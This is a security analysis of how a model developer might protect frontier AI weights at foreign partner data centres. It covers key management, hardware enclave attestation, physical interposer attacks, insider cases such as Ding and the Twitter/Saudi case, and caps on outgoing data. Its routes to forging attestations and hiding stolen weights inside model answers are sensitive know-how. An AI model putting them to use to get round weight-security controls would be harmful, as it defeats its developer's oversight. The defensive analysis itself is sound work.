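The cloud provider's key management service (KMS) is the most convenient option. In the paper's example of how it can fail, an attacker hijacks a developer's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, and finds the key that protects them. The attacker then edits the key's policy to give the hijacked account access. This lets the attacker use the KMS to decrypt the weights without breaking the encryption or attacking the TEE.

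AWS's published tools support this arrangement. In an example on its technical blog, AWS encrypts a publicly available model and has its key management service release the key only to an enclave with a valid attestation. The example runs on a server without a GPU, so it shows how to release a key safely but not how to protect a large model while it runs.

If a cloud KMS for a partner site is in another country, the host country's police cannot seize it. But if AWS runs the machines, holds the keys and vouches for the attestation, the developer depends on AWS for all three. Running the KMS on the developer's own machine removes much of that dependence. The developer can log each request for the key and refuse the next one, which gives it a possible off switch. However, an air-gapped site cannot reach the developer's machine, and a site with an unreliable connection might be unable to restart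 its model.

RAND's SL4 and SL5 requirements in effect call for a KMS inside the TEE, because the key must be generated there and never leave. This keeps the key from cloud administrators and the developer's staff. But some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key has to stay in the memory of a machine that never shuts down. The host could destroy the key by cutting the power, and the developer would then have to supply the weights again. The host could also withhold the KMS's logs from the developer.

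If the host is hostile and the site has a network connection, I expect a KMS on the developer's own machine abroad to be the best of the three.

The host cannot seize that machine, no cloud administrator can edit its policy, and the developer keeps a record of every release. For an especially dangerous model, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline except when a site needs to load the weights.

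The developer also has to keep the list of approved programs up to date. If it finds a flaw in an enclave program and replaces the program, the host may still have the old version. The host can start that version in a genuine TEE and obtain a genuine attestation. Unless the developer has removed the old measurement from the list, the KMS will send the key to a program that the host knows how to break into.

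### Why everyone must be able to check the program

A measurement identifies a program but does not show that the program is safe. Asad and colleagues note that the hardware will measure and sign software even if it contains a backdoor. Somebody has to read the source code and confirm that it does nothing with the weights or the prompts beyond what inference requires.

The developer needs to know that the loader will not write the weights to the host's disk, and a ministry needs to know that it will not send prompts abroad. So that both can check, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the developer and the operator share the loader's source code or publish it. Users can check the code too only if it is published. Publishing it need not endanger the weights, because the loader contains no secrets.

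If one party compiles the code alone, it could add something that the others did not see when they read the source. The best remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who starts from the same source code gets an identical file. One party publishes the finished program, and the others build it themselves and compare the results. Every stage has to be reproducible, from compiling the code to packaging the enclave. If this is impossible, experts can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, or all parties can adopt a program that a trusted outsider has built and checked.

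Attackers also have good reason to target the computers used to build the program, because malicious code inserted there ends up inside the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend using as little outside software as possible, and cite a 2016 conference talk which showed that tools for building Intel enclaves were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker could have altered them.

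AWS's attestation feature is easiest to use for customers who build their own machine images. In an AI Factory, AWS supplies the model service, so Anthropic and the host would need source code and reference measurements from AWS to do the same check.

### What the design takes for granted

The procedure depends on the secret that the manufacturer places in the chip. Someone who extracts it can forge attestations, so the KMS will send the key to an ordinary program that only appears to run in a TEE. Asad and colleagues report that researchers have done this with AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP chips by combining several firmware flaws. A developer can refuse to release keys to older chips, but only once it knows about the flaw. It must also trust the manufacturer, which could be compromised or come under pressure from its own government.

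The enclave program has to be free of serious bugs, and having every party read its code does not guarantee that. A mistake in how it handles users' text and files could let an attacker take control from inside the enclave. At a partner site the host is often a user too, so it can send as many malicious requests as it likes without touching the hardware.

The measurement must also reflect the program's actual state. Some enclaves can start in a debugging mode that lets the operator watch them, and a KMS that releases keys to an enclave in this mode effectively exposes the weights to the operator. The developer must ensure that the KMS checks signatures correctly, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe as a difficult engineering task for developers who build their own KMS.

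Even a perfect TEE would not stop the host from cutting the power, or from keeping the encrypted weights for years in case someone steals the key or breaks the encryption. AMD's threat model, like those of commercial AI chips, does not cover physical attacks by whoever holds the running machine.

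## Does hardware protection hold when the host can open the server?

Hardware protection built on today's Intel and AMD server processors does not hold against a host that can open the machine. Researchers defeated it three times in 2025 with equipment costing less than $1,000, and in 2026 two others broke an older AMD chip with software alone. None of them has reported anyone using these attacks outside a laboratory, and none tried to steal a proprietary model. But they obtained the kinds of keys that determine whether a developer's systems will release its weights.

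### Why encrypted memory can give secrets away

A TEE stores most of its working data, encrypted, in ordinary memory modules that plug into slots near the processor. On Intel's and AMD's server chips, writing the same data to the same address produces the same encrypted text until the encryption key changes. An eavesdropper who taps the connection between the memory and the processor cannot decrypt the text but can see when a value recurs. Some cryptographic calculations repeatedly use a small set of values, and the pattern of repeats can reveal the secret key they use.

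Intel's older design for personal computers was stronger than its server versions. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel weakened the encryption to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The server versions also lack the older design's protection against someone who alters the memory or restores an old copy.

To exploit these weaknesses, an attacker fits an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that an attacker could learn from this connection which memory addresses a protected program was using. Chuang and colleagues put the cost of such earlier equipment at about $170,000 and built their own from second-hand parts for under $1,000.

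### Four attacks and what they obtained

The attacks target Intel's SGX, which protects a single program, and Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which each protect a whole virtual machine. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap (described in SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*) and TEE.fail. A team led from KU Leuven in Belgium developed Battering RAM. Shen and Qin (2026) present the AMD result in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*.

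| Attack | Tested on | Access and equipment | Obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Open server; under $1,000 | The machine's attestation key, within 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Open server; under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Open server and control of its operating system; under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; on AMD, signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine |
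| EPYC Milan extraction (2026) | AMD EPYC 7413, a first-generation SEV-SNP chip | Administrator's control and the ability to rewrite firmware; no need to open the server | The chip's root secret, which allows forged attestations |

TEE.fail matters most for AI servers because it works on recent machines. WireTap and Battering RAM require DDR4, an older type of memory, and Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists only third-generation Xeon processors as affected by them, but lists the fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6 as affected by TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues took an attestation key from a machine with Intel's highest trust rating, so a developer checking that machine would have seen nothing wrong.

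The attack can also be quick enough to fit into a routine maintenance visit. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives a time of about 15 minutes. Bruce Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a news report that says three minutes.

Battering RAM shows why software fixes may not last. Its predecessor, BadRAM, needed only $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. Shen and Qin note that Battering RAM evades a check made when the machine starts. Its interposer behaves normally at first, then redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls "with just a flip of a switch," as its inventors told The Hacker News (2025). KU Leuven says the attack leaves no trace, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that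 nobody has used it.

TEE.fail achieved less on AMD's chips than on Intel's. Chuang and colleagues did not report extracting AMD's attestation key. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that Intel's TEEs keep their attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can expose them.

Shen and Qin obtained AMD's root secret by a different method. They exploited a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security processor, and found that AMD had not properly protected the secret. An attacker who has it can forge a report for any firmware version, so a report that shows the latest updates doesn't prove that they are installed. A developer should therefore refuse every Milan chip, whatever firmware it reports. The attack is a particular concern where the host's own staff administer the machines, because they would already have the access it requires.

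### From a forged attestation to the weights

The key management service (KMS) checks only a machine's attestation before releasing the key to the weights. A host with a stolen attestation key could therefore sign a false report and obtain the key to the weights on an unprotected machine. The host could then decrypt its copy of the weights on site, without a large network transfer that the developer might notice.

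The host might not have to touch the machine that runs the model. It could buy a similar server, extract that server's key in a laboratory and use it to sign the false report. Chuang and colleagues say that a leaked key lets them sign forged attestations on any processor. The host would also control the operating system on its own server, which it would not at a site where AWS runs the machines. The KMS can block this attack only if it accepts only individual processors on a fixed list.

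Such a list would not stop a host from reading keys directly from the running server. Chuang and colleagues took a private key from a protected program on the blockchain network Secret without attacking its attestation. A host could similarly target the private key that a loader uses to decrypt the KMS's reply. However, Chuang and colleagues did not test the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose, in which the loader creates a new key at every start. The host would also have to tamper with a server that somebody else was operating. This is harder than working in a laboratory, but a state with years to prepare could plausibly do it.

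The theft might look like an ordinary restart in the developer's log. The developer could compare each release of the key with the restarts it knows about, and keep the KMS offline the rest of the time. The host would then need a pretext, such as a power fault, to have the model reloaded, but it would only need to succeed once.

Each additional site makes the weights harder to protect. The Ritual essay points out that running a service with several operators makes it easier to catch one that falsifies results, but harder to keep a secret that all of them hold. If a developer places the same model in ten countries, the secrecy of its weights depends on the least secure site.

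### Borrowed GPU attestations

The GPUs that hold the weights are also vulnerable, because Nvidia's protection relies on a TEE on the CPU. Chuang and colleagues also exploited a gap in Nvidia's attestation. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a copy of an October 2025 news report, explains that Nvidia's attestation reports were not tied to a particular virtual machine, so the researchers could present a report from a GPU in another computer as their own. They ran the front end of a language-model service without TEE protection, and it still passed Nvidia's check.

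There is no clear public confirmation that Nvidia has closed this gap. In June, Intel (2026) described a service that checks a virtual machine and its Nvidia GPUs in one procedure, and listed the H100 and B200 among the supported chips. The service would make a borrowed report harder to use if it proves that both reports come from the same machine, but checking them together does not by itself prove this.

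Even a proper link between the CPU and GPU would be only as reliable as the CPU's attestation. A host that can forge that attestation might connect a genuine GPU to an unprotected machine and obtain a genuine report for the GPU.

A physical attack could also compromise the unencrypted traffic between Hopper GPUs, according to a reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. The reply adds that the connection is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to find equipment that can decode it. This would be less of an obstacle for an intelligence service than for a hobbyist.

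### The chip makers' position

Intel and AMD do not dispute the interposer attacks. Intel says TEE.fail does not change its view that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it could not fix the memory encryption of existing processors through microcode, the built-in processor instructions that the maker can update. The weakness will therefore remain until the owners replace the chips.

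AMD responded differently to Shen and Qin, since their attack needs only software and falls within the usual threat model. An internal AMD expert saw no need for action because the attack begins with a flaw the company had already disclosed. That is a weak reason for a developer to keep trusting these chips, because AMD did not tell customers in the earlier disclosure that the root secret was exposed.

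Chip makers intend their chips to resist some physical attacks. According to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), memory encryption protects against someone who removes a memory module and reads it later. The makers don't design the chips to resist active tampering with a running machine, and expect the data centre to prevent it.

For a large cloud provider, this is a sensible division of labour. The Ritual essay describes armed guards and biometric checks at Google's data centres, where an attacker would have to bring in equipment, fit it to a live server and get the data out. It also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple in 2025. She thinks the technology is meant to make it too expensive for anyone to force a provider to hand over customers' data, and that it is a mistake to treat the host as an enemy to be kept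 out. A provider that stole from its customers could lose its whole business if one employee spoke out.

Schneier takes the opposite view, writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". His objection is the stronger one at a sovereign partner facility, because the guards answer to the host or its landlord and the host government does not depend on cloud customers for its income. KU Leuven says the access its attack needs could come from data-centre maintenance staff or large-scale government surveillance. The chip makers have openly stated the limits of their products, which do not offer developers protection against the owner of the building.

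The host is also vulnerable to the operator. A ministry may choose confidential computing so that a foreign cloud company cannot read its prompts, but the company's repair technicians could use the same attacks to read them.

### Remedies when the data centre's owner is the suspect

Most proposed remedies try to prove that a server is in a well-guarded place. Rezabek and colleagues combine the processor's attestation with a signed statement from a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip whose certificate comes from the cloud provider, to show that both statements come from the same machine. They built a working version on Google Cloud. It stops an attacker from passing off a server in a private laboratory as one of Google's. But Rezabek and colleagues assume that the data centre's owner is honest, because the damage to its reputation from an attack would outweigh any gain. Proving the server's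 location doesn't protect it from a dishonest owner, who can physically reach it there.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor is simpler. An organisation signs a certificate for the unique identity number of each of its processors, and a key management service can then reject every other processor. The check adds about five milliseconds. The design covers chips from Intel, AMD and Arm. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD offers one mainly for cloud providers. Sakurai's threat model explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines.

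The value of such a scheme at a partner site depends on who signs. If the host signs, a hostile host can approve any server. If AWS or the developer records the processors before delivery, the host can no longer use a server bought elsewhere and has to attack one of the delivered machines. This is a real improvement at low cost, but it does not protect the delivered machines themselves.

A developer could also require a second kind of TEE to verify the first, so that the host would have to defeat two designs. But both would be in the host's facility, and the TEE.fail attack worked on both Intel and AMD chips. Sakurai's proposal does not use a second kind of TEE this way, although its subtitle calls it "cross-TEE".

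The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations that keeps a shared register of trusted machines, relies less on the owner's word because its members inspect each server in person before adding it. According to the Ritual essay, only these inspections are in operation, and continuous monitoring is still planned. An inspection shows who controlled the server that day, but the owner can still open it later.

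Tamper-evident enclosures could help, because a seal would provide the evidence of tampering that Battering RAM does not leave, if an inspector independent of the host checked it. The seal would deter a host that fears being caught, but the host might still steal the weights before the next inspection. An enclosure that erases its keys when someone opens it would offer stronger protection, because it would work without the host's cooperation. Makers of hardware security modules, the devices that banks and others use to store keys, already build in anti-tamper mechanisms. A full AI server is much harder to enclose because it needs cooling and regular repairs. None of the teams behind these attacks tested such a design.

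Randomised memory encryption would remove the weakness, so it would work even against a hostile owner. The processor would encrypt a value differently each time it wrote it, so an eavesdropper would see no repeats. The processor would also have to detect altered or outdated memory to stop attacks like Battering RAM. Both changes require new hardware. Sakurai reports that Intel discontinued its older, more resistant design partly because it was slow, and considers waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic as of 2026.

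As a stopgap, programmers can mix random data into sensitive parts of memory so that the encrypted text seldom repeats. SecurityWeek lists this among the defences the WireTap researchers proposed. A developer could protect its own loader this way, but only Intel can change the program that holds Intel's attestation key.

### What is known about AWS Nitro

None of the four attacks targeted Nitro, so they don't show whether it is vulnerable. Outside analysis of Nitro deals mainly with software. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, considers an attacker who controls the operating system of the virtual machine the enclave belongs to, but not one who physically tampers with the server.

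The Ritual essay says that Nitro is not a hardware TEE in the sense that Intel's and AMD's products are, and that it would not protect against an AWS insider with physical access. If so, a host with physical access might also get past it. But the essay is one practitioner's judgement of AWS's ordinary cloud, and it does not cover Nitro v7, the version in AI Factories.

Nitro has one advantage over the systems the researchers broke. Only AWS can issue a Nitro attestation, so a host could not forge one with a key taken from an Intel server bought elsewhere. The host would have to attack the running machine or extract a signing key from AWS's own equipment, which in an AI Factory is in the customer's building. Amazon has not said publicly whether the security requirements Anthropic set cover a customer who opens the server.

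## What can staff with legitimate access do, and how is that limited?

Staff who guard, repair and administer the machines in a partner facility already have much of the access that an outside attacker would need to gain. A technician replacing a fan could also install an interposer, and an administrator may be able to change a key policy without touching the hardware.

### Who can reach what

| Role | Access the job normally gives | What a disloyal employee could do |
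|---|---|---|
| Guard | Doors, cages, visitor lists and cameras | Let an attacker in, or look away while someone removes a disk |
| Hardware technician | Open servers, disks and spare parts | Fit an interposer, install a doctored part, or keep a "failed" disk that holds encrypted weights |
| Cloud administrator | The control plane | Grant permissions, redirect logs, or stop the model |
| Developer's engineer | The loader's source code, the list of approved programs, and sometimes readable weights at headquarters | Approve a program with a backdoor, or copy the weights before they ship |
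| Support contractor | Cooling, power and cabling, or remote repair sessions | Carry in equipment, or disguise a harmful change as a repair |

Few of these people could take usable weights alone. A technician might leave with a disk of encrypted weights but no key, while an administrator might obtain a key but have no way to carry terabytes out of the building. Together, they could get both the weights and the key. A host that employs everyone could order them to cooperate. That would be harder in an AWS AI Factory, because the guards work for the customer or its landlord and the administrators work for AWS.

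Some of the developer's own engineers can probably read the weights at headquarters and could copy them there, whatever the security at the partner site. As AWS describes AI Factories, Anthropic's staff do not operate the machines in them. Anthropic's own insiders are therefore mainly a risk at headquarters, and the risk on site comes from people whom Anthropic neither hires nor supervises.

Administrators need particular attention because they can reach so many machines at once. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares existing security standards with the needs of AI data centres, and warns that an intruder who compromises the control plane can spread across a whole cluster. The control plane includes baseboard management controllers, small computers built into servers that let an administrator restart a machine or replace its firmware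 remotely. The foundation advises operators to isolate the network connecting these controllers and give it the highest level of protection. Its analysis covers training centres with one owner and one tenant. The foundation expects inference and other forms of ownership to complicate the problem, and a partner facility involves both.

### What insiders have done

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the supercomputing data centres where it trains and runs AI models. The job gave him access to confidential information about the chips, the software that coordinates them and the models. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which summarises his 2024 indictment, he uploaded documents to a personal account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. He copied material from Google's files into the Notes application on his work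 laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. This got the material past the software Google uses to spot confidential data leaving its network. In the same period, a Chinese startup offered him the post of chief technology officer, and he spent almost five months in China, where he met investors.

Ding later founded his own company and presented it at an investor conference in Beijing in November 2023. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* reports that Google learned of the company only in late December, 19 months after the first upload. When its security staff checked surveillance footage, they saw a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was in China. The colleague said Ding had asked for the favour.

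A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft counts stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

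The secrets in the case concerned Google's chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. They did not include model weights, which Ding could not have taken the same way because terabytes of data are too large to paste into a notes application. His method would have worked for a decryption key, which is only a line of text.

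Saudi Arabia's recruitment of Twitter employees is closer to the threat at a partner facility, because a state bought access from people inside a company. Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen, managed Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. The federal appeals court ruling in *United States v. Abouammo* (9th Cir. 2024) describes his dealings with Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, now the Saudi crown prince. Their dealings began with an office tour in June 2014 and a request to verify the prince's account. That December, Binasaker gave Abouammo a luxury watch, which he later tried to sell for $42,000. Binasaker then sent him a dossier on an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption. Abouammo repeatedly looked up the account holder's email address and phone number in an internal tool called Profile Viewer. Binasaker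 paid him $300,000 in three transfers, two of them after Abouammo left Twitter in May 2015.

Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, had a more technical job at Twitter, as a site reliability engineer. WNYC's *2 Former Twitter Employees Charged With Spying For Saudi Arabia* quotes a criminal complaint alleging that he accessed the data of more than 6,000 users between May and November 2015. Saudi police had filed emergency requests with Twitter about at least 33 of those accounts. The Saudi government therefore seems to have sought information about some of the same people through both official requests and an insider.

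Twitter received a warning about Alzabarah in late 2015. After the company questioned him, he fled with his family to Saudi Arabia, where he got a job at the crown prince's foundation. The Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* describes the charges American prosecutors later brought, when he was already out of their reach. If a host government recruited an employee at a partner site, he would not have to flee, because he would already be on its territory and the local police would answer to it.

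FBI agents interviewed Abouammo in October 2018, almost four years after he first looked up the account. A jury convicted him in 2022, and the judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions but ordered a new sentencing. In June the Supreme Court overturned his conviction on one count, for faking an invoice to mislead the FBI, because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state. The ruling did not affect his conviction for acting as an unregistered foreign agent, according to *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case* (Raymond, 2026).

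Binasaker wanted to know who was behind the accounts and had no use for Twitter's technology. A host might likewise bribe staff for records of what each user asked a model, even if it had no interest in the weights. A government looking for its critics would want any log that a developer keeps to detect misuse.

Supervision of staff with legitimate access can be weak. In July 2025 the American investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's computer systems. American citizens with security clearances, known as digital escorts, were supposed to supervise the work but often lacked the expertise to judge it. The arrangement had lasted nearly a decade, and Microsoft used a similar one in a cloud for other parts of the government, including the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. None of the engineers is known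 to have been recruited to spy.

Microsoft says it disclosed the arrangement, but the security plan that ProPublica obtained mentions neither the operations in China nor any foreign engineers. A developer whose weights are on another company's machines would depend on a similar document to learn who repairs those machines. The Pentagon sent Microsoft a letter of concern and opened an investigation into whether any of the engineers had compromised national security. In September it banned vendors from using staff in China and required them to keep a digital record of all maintenance by foreign engineers, ProPublica reported.

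These cases are good evidence that outsiders recruit staff who have useful access, and that employers can take months or years to find out. None is a known theft of a frontier model's weights, however, and none took place at a partner facility. The cases probably understate the risk from insiders, since the public record contains only those who were caught, and careless insiders are easier to catch. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official, told The Wire China that Ding had behaved more blatantly than people in similar cases. The judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Even so, Ding went on uploading for almost a year, and an insider backed by an intelligence service would be more careful.

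### How the usual controls fail

Two-person approval requires a second employee to agree before the system acts on a request for a change or a key. This stops a lone thief if the second person is able and willing to refuse. Microsoft's escorts were often unable to refuse because they did not understand the work. Others may be unwilling because people do favours for coworkers, as when a colleague scanned Ding's badge. At a partner site, both approvers may also answer to the same government.

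The developer can avoid that last problem by requiring one of the two approvals to come from its own staff abroad. But a broken connection would then delay maintenance, and the host would have to accept that a foreign company can block changes to equipment in its building. The host may tolerate this for rare and sensitive steps, such as releasing a key, but is unlikely to accept it for everyday repairs.

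Under time-limited access, engineers have no standing permissions. They request access for a particular task, and it expires after, say, an hour. This makes a stolen password much less useful, and each request leaves a record. A patient insider can still wait for genuine tasks and take a little data each time. Most such systems also need an emergency override, because staff may have to repair a failed server before a request can be processed, and a host that controls the power supply can create an emergency at any time. Time limits also work poorly for physical access, because a device that a technician hides in a server stays there after his permission expires.

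Operators can also refuse to run any software that lacks a valid signature, and sign it only after a second engineer has read the changes. An administrator then cannot simply install a program that copies the weights. But reviewers miss harmful changes, especially in an urgent update, and whoever controls the signing key can approve anything. Much of the code in an AI server comes from other companies. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that accelerators, network cards and switches all have their own firmware, and that buyers have little leverage over the few companies that make them. An insider who can edit the policy governing a key doesn't need to change any code, so operators have to review settings as strictly as programs.

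Logs are more trustworthy if the system copies each entry immediately to storage that the site's administrators cannot alter. But a log helps only if someone recognises that an entry is suspicious, and an insider's actions often look like ordinary work. Twitter's records showed which accounts Abouammo had opened, but not what he did next. Investigators never recovered his encrypted messages, so prosecutors had only circumstantial evidence that he passed anything on. Records can also be wrong, as when Google's badge records placed Ding in an office while he was far away.

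AI clusters are also unusually hard to monitor. Most of their traffic runs between machines inside the building, where, according to the foundation, there may be no inspection points and ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up. A guard on the outer connection would miss much of what an administrator does inside. Checking each release of the key against known restarts is easier, because a developer that keeps control of the KMS can do it without monitoring the whole cluster.

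### What AWS Nitro removes

AWS has gone further and tried to remove the access. In a conventional cloud, an administrator can log in to the machine that runs customers' virtual machines and may then be able to read their memory. AWS says that its Nitro system has no such login. Instead, it says, staff manage the machines through administrative APIs, which are fixed sets of commands, and none of these can reach a customer's content. AWS also says its employees cannot read customer content on encrypted storage volumes. If these claims are true, someone who bribed an AWS administrator would get much less than the Saudi government got at Twitter. AWS has since written its commitments about Nitro into its service terms, which should give customers a legal claim if AWS breaks them.

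The main outside evidence is a review by NCC Group, which AWS hired in the last quarter of 2022 to examine Nitro's architecture, with a focus on AWS's claims about the security of the APIs (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*). NCC found no gaps that would compromise those claims, but AWS quotes it as limiting this finding with the words "as a matter of design". The finding therefore does not establish that every machine matches the design, or that nobody has tampered with one since.

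The review is also too old to settle the question for AI Factories. NCC did the work three years before AWS launched them and four years before AWS presented Nitro v7. Redford's description mentions no machines in customers' buildings. The findings may well hold for v7 if AWS has kept the same basic design, but that is an inference, and a developer whose weights are at risk should want a new review.

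AWS's claims are about customer content, but in an AI Factory the customer is the bank or the ministry, and the weights belong to Anthropic, a supplier. AWS says that its AI services inherit Nitro's protections, which probably do keep people who manage the hardware away from the weights. They would not keep out the people who write the model service, which AWS also supplies. An engineer who hid a function in that software would not need to log in, because the altered program would already be running where the weights are readable. The model developer has to rely on code review and attestation to guard against this.

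Administrators also keep their ordinary powers over the control plane. These powers do not expose the weights if the developer guards its keys well, but they still allow administrators to interrupt the service or switch off a safeguard.

Technicians' physical access remains the largest gap, because a physical attack does not use the APIs that NCC examined. AWS's post on AI sovereignty does not explain who may open a server at a customer's site or who watches while it is open. A more useful review would examine Nitro v7 in a customer's building, include a tester acting as a corrupt technician, and trace an update to the model service from the engineer to the server that runs it.

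### Vetting people who live under the host's law

Even with all these controls, the developer has to trust some people, and employers use vetting to choose them. An investigator might look into a candidate's debts, criminal record and foreign contacts. Vetting can exclude people with obvious problems, but it happens too early to catch many insiders. Abouammo joined Twitter in 2013 and met Binasaker the following year. Ding had worked at Google for three years before he began to copy files. Repeated checks would have had a better chance of catching them, particularly Ding, who spent months abroad and was publicly running another company.

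Nationality is a poor predictor of which employees will betray their employer. Abouammo was an American working in San Francisco. Ding is a Chinese national, but he seems to have acted mainly for his own business, and the court did not find enough evidence that he meant to help the Chinese state. Citizenship and residence matter mainly because they determine which government can put pressure on a person.

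*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, suggests giving developers in the United States wider access to the government's vetting programmes. That would be useful for engineers at headquarters and perhaps for Americans sent abroad. It would do little for a technician who has always lived in the host country, because American investigators would need local records and references, which the host's authorities could withhold or invent.

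Security clearance by the host state can help protect against a third state or a corrupt employee. The host's security service knows the country and has good reason to be thorough, since a breach could expose its own ministries' prompts. If the host itself is hostile, clearance doesn't protect the weights and can make theft easier, because it identifies the staff most loyal to the state that wants them.

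Even an honest employee may be unable to refuse a request from the state. In its reporting on Microsoft, ProPublica cites experts who say that Chinese citizens can hardly resist a direct request from the security forces. Courts in some partner states would protect an employee who refused an improper order, but a technician with a home and family in the country has strong reasons to comply whatever the law says. Pressure can also build without a formal order. Abouammo, who was living in California at the time, told the FBI that "mounting pressure" from his Saudi contacts was one reason he left Twitter.

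Sending in foreign staff would only partly solve this, because they would need visas and the host's police could detain them. The host may also insist on its own citizens. A ministry that depends on a foreign model has as much reason to ask who maintains its systems as the Pentagon had when it banned engineers in China from maintaining US defense systems.

Dividing the work could satisfy both sides better than arguing over staff nationality. The host's citizens could look after the building and escort visitors, the operator's staff could work on the machines, and nobody on site could obtain a key without the developer's approval from abroad. This would also protect local staff, since officials have little to gain by threatening a technician who cannot get the key. Officials could still order the technician to fit an interposer, so the developer would want someone from another employer present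 whenever a server is open.

That second person might also be the only witness if a colleague copies a disk. A guard or technician at a partner site would need a way to tell the developer without going through the host. Mitch and colleagues include whistleblower protection among the checks in the strictest regime they outline, under which the US government would enforce security standards. But in some countries, an employee who reported a secret state order to a foreign company would risk prison, and the developer could do little to help.

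## What would it take to stop a state from removing the weights?

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. A thief with a 1 gigabit per second connection, which many homes have, could send it out of a building in about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second, the transfer would take about 93 days. An operator can make theft over the network very slow by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

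### Limits on outgoing data

The limit on outgoing data can't be zero, because the facility has to send out the model's answers. A token from a vocabulary of about 131,000 carries at most 17 bits, so a service that produces a million tokens per second needs about 17 megabits per second for answers alone. An attacker who controlled the software could use that bandwidth to send out pieces of the weights.

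| Route out of the building | Stolen bits per second | Time to send the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1-gigabit link, fully used | 1 billion | 2.2 hours |
| 1-megabit link, fully used | 1 million | 93 days |
| Answers at a million tokens per second, every bit misused | 17 million | 5.4 days |
| The same answers, one bit in a hundred misused | 170,000 | 545 days |

Users would soon notice if all their answers turned into gibberish. A more careful attacker would hide the stolen data in answers that read normally, for instance by choosing between equally good words, but could then use only a small part of the channel. Small sites are easier to protect. A site that produces 10,000 tokens per second needs a hundredth of the capacity, so even an attacker who misused all of it would need 545 days to remove the weights.

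A slow theft is also worth less. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, a rival could train an equally good model after 545 days with about a fifth of the original computing power. However, a thief who accepted a slightly worse copy could round each weight to half a byte, which would halve all these theft times.

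The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for hardware to enforce the limit on outgoing data, so that it holds even if nobody detects the theft. It suggests shrinking the output before it leaves, for example by sending only the final answer without the model's intermediate reasoning. It does not yet set a number for the limit, which will depend on the size of the model and the expected attacker. The method works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave.

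Limits on outgoing data do not stop someone from removing a drive or a server. A terabyte fits on a solid-state drive that a technician can put in a pocket. The limits also cannot protect the decryption key, because a 256-bit key would cross a 1-megabit-per-second link in about a quarter of a millisecond. A host could still use a forged attestation to decrypt the weights on site, or connect its own cable between the servers and the limiter. The limits are therefore most useful when the host is honest and the thief is working remotely.

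### What ordinary certificates leave out

Data centres often advertise that they meet general security standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2. The Foundation for American Innovation compared such standards and found that they were not designed for centres that train frontier models. For example, they do not define model weights as critical data. Outside classified settings, they also rarely recommend enough protection against spies who pick up a machine's radio or electrical emissions.

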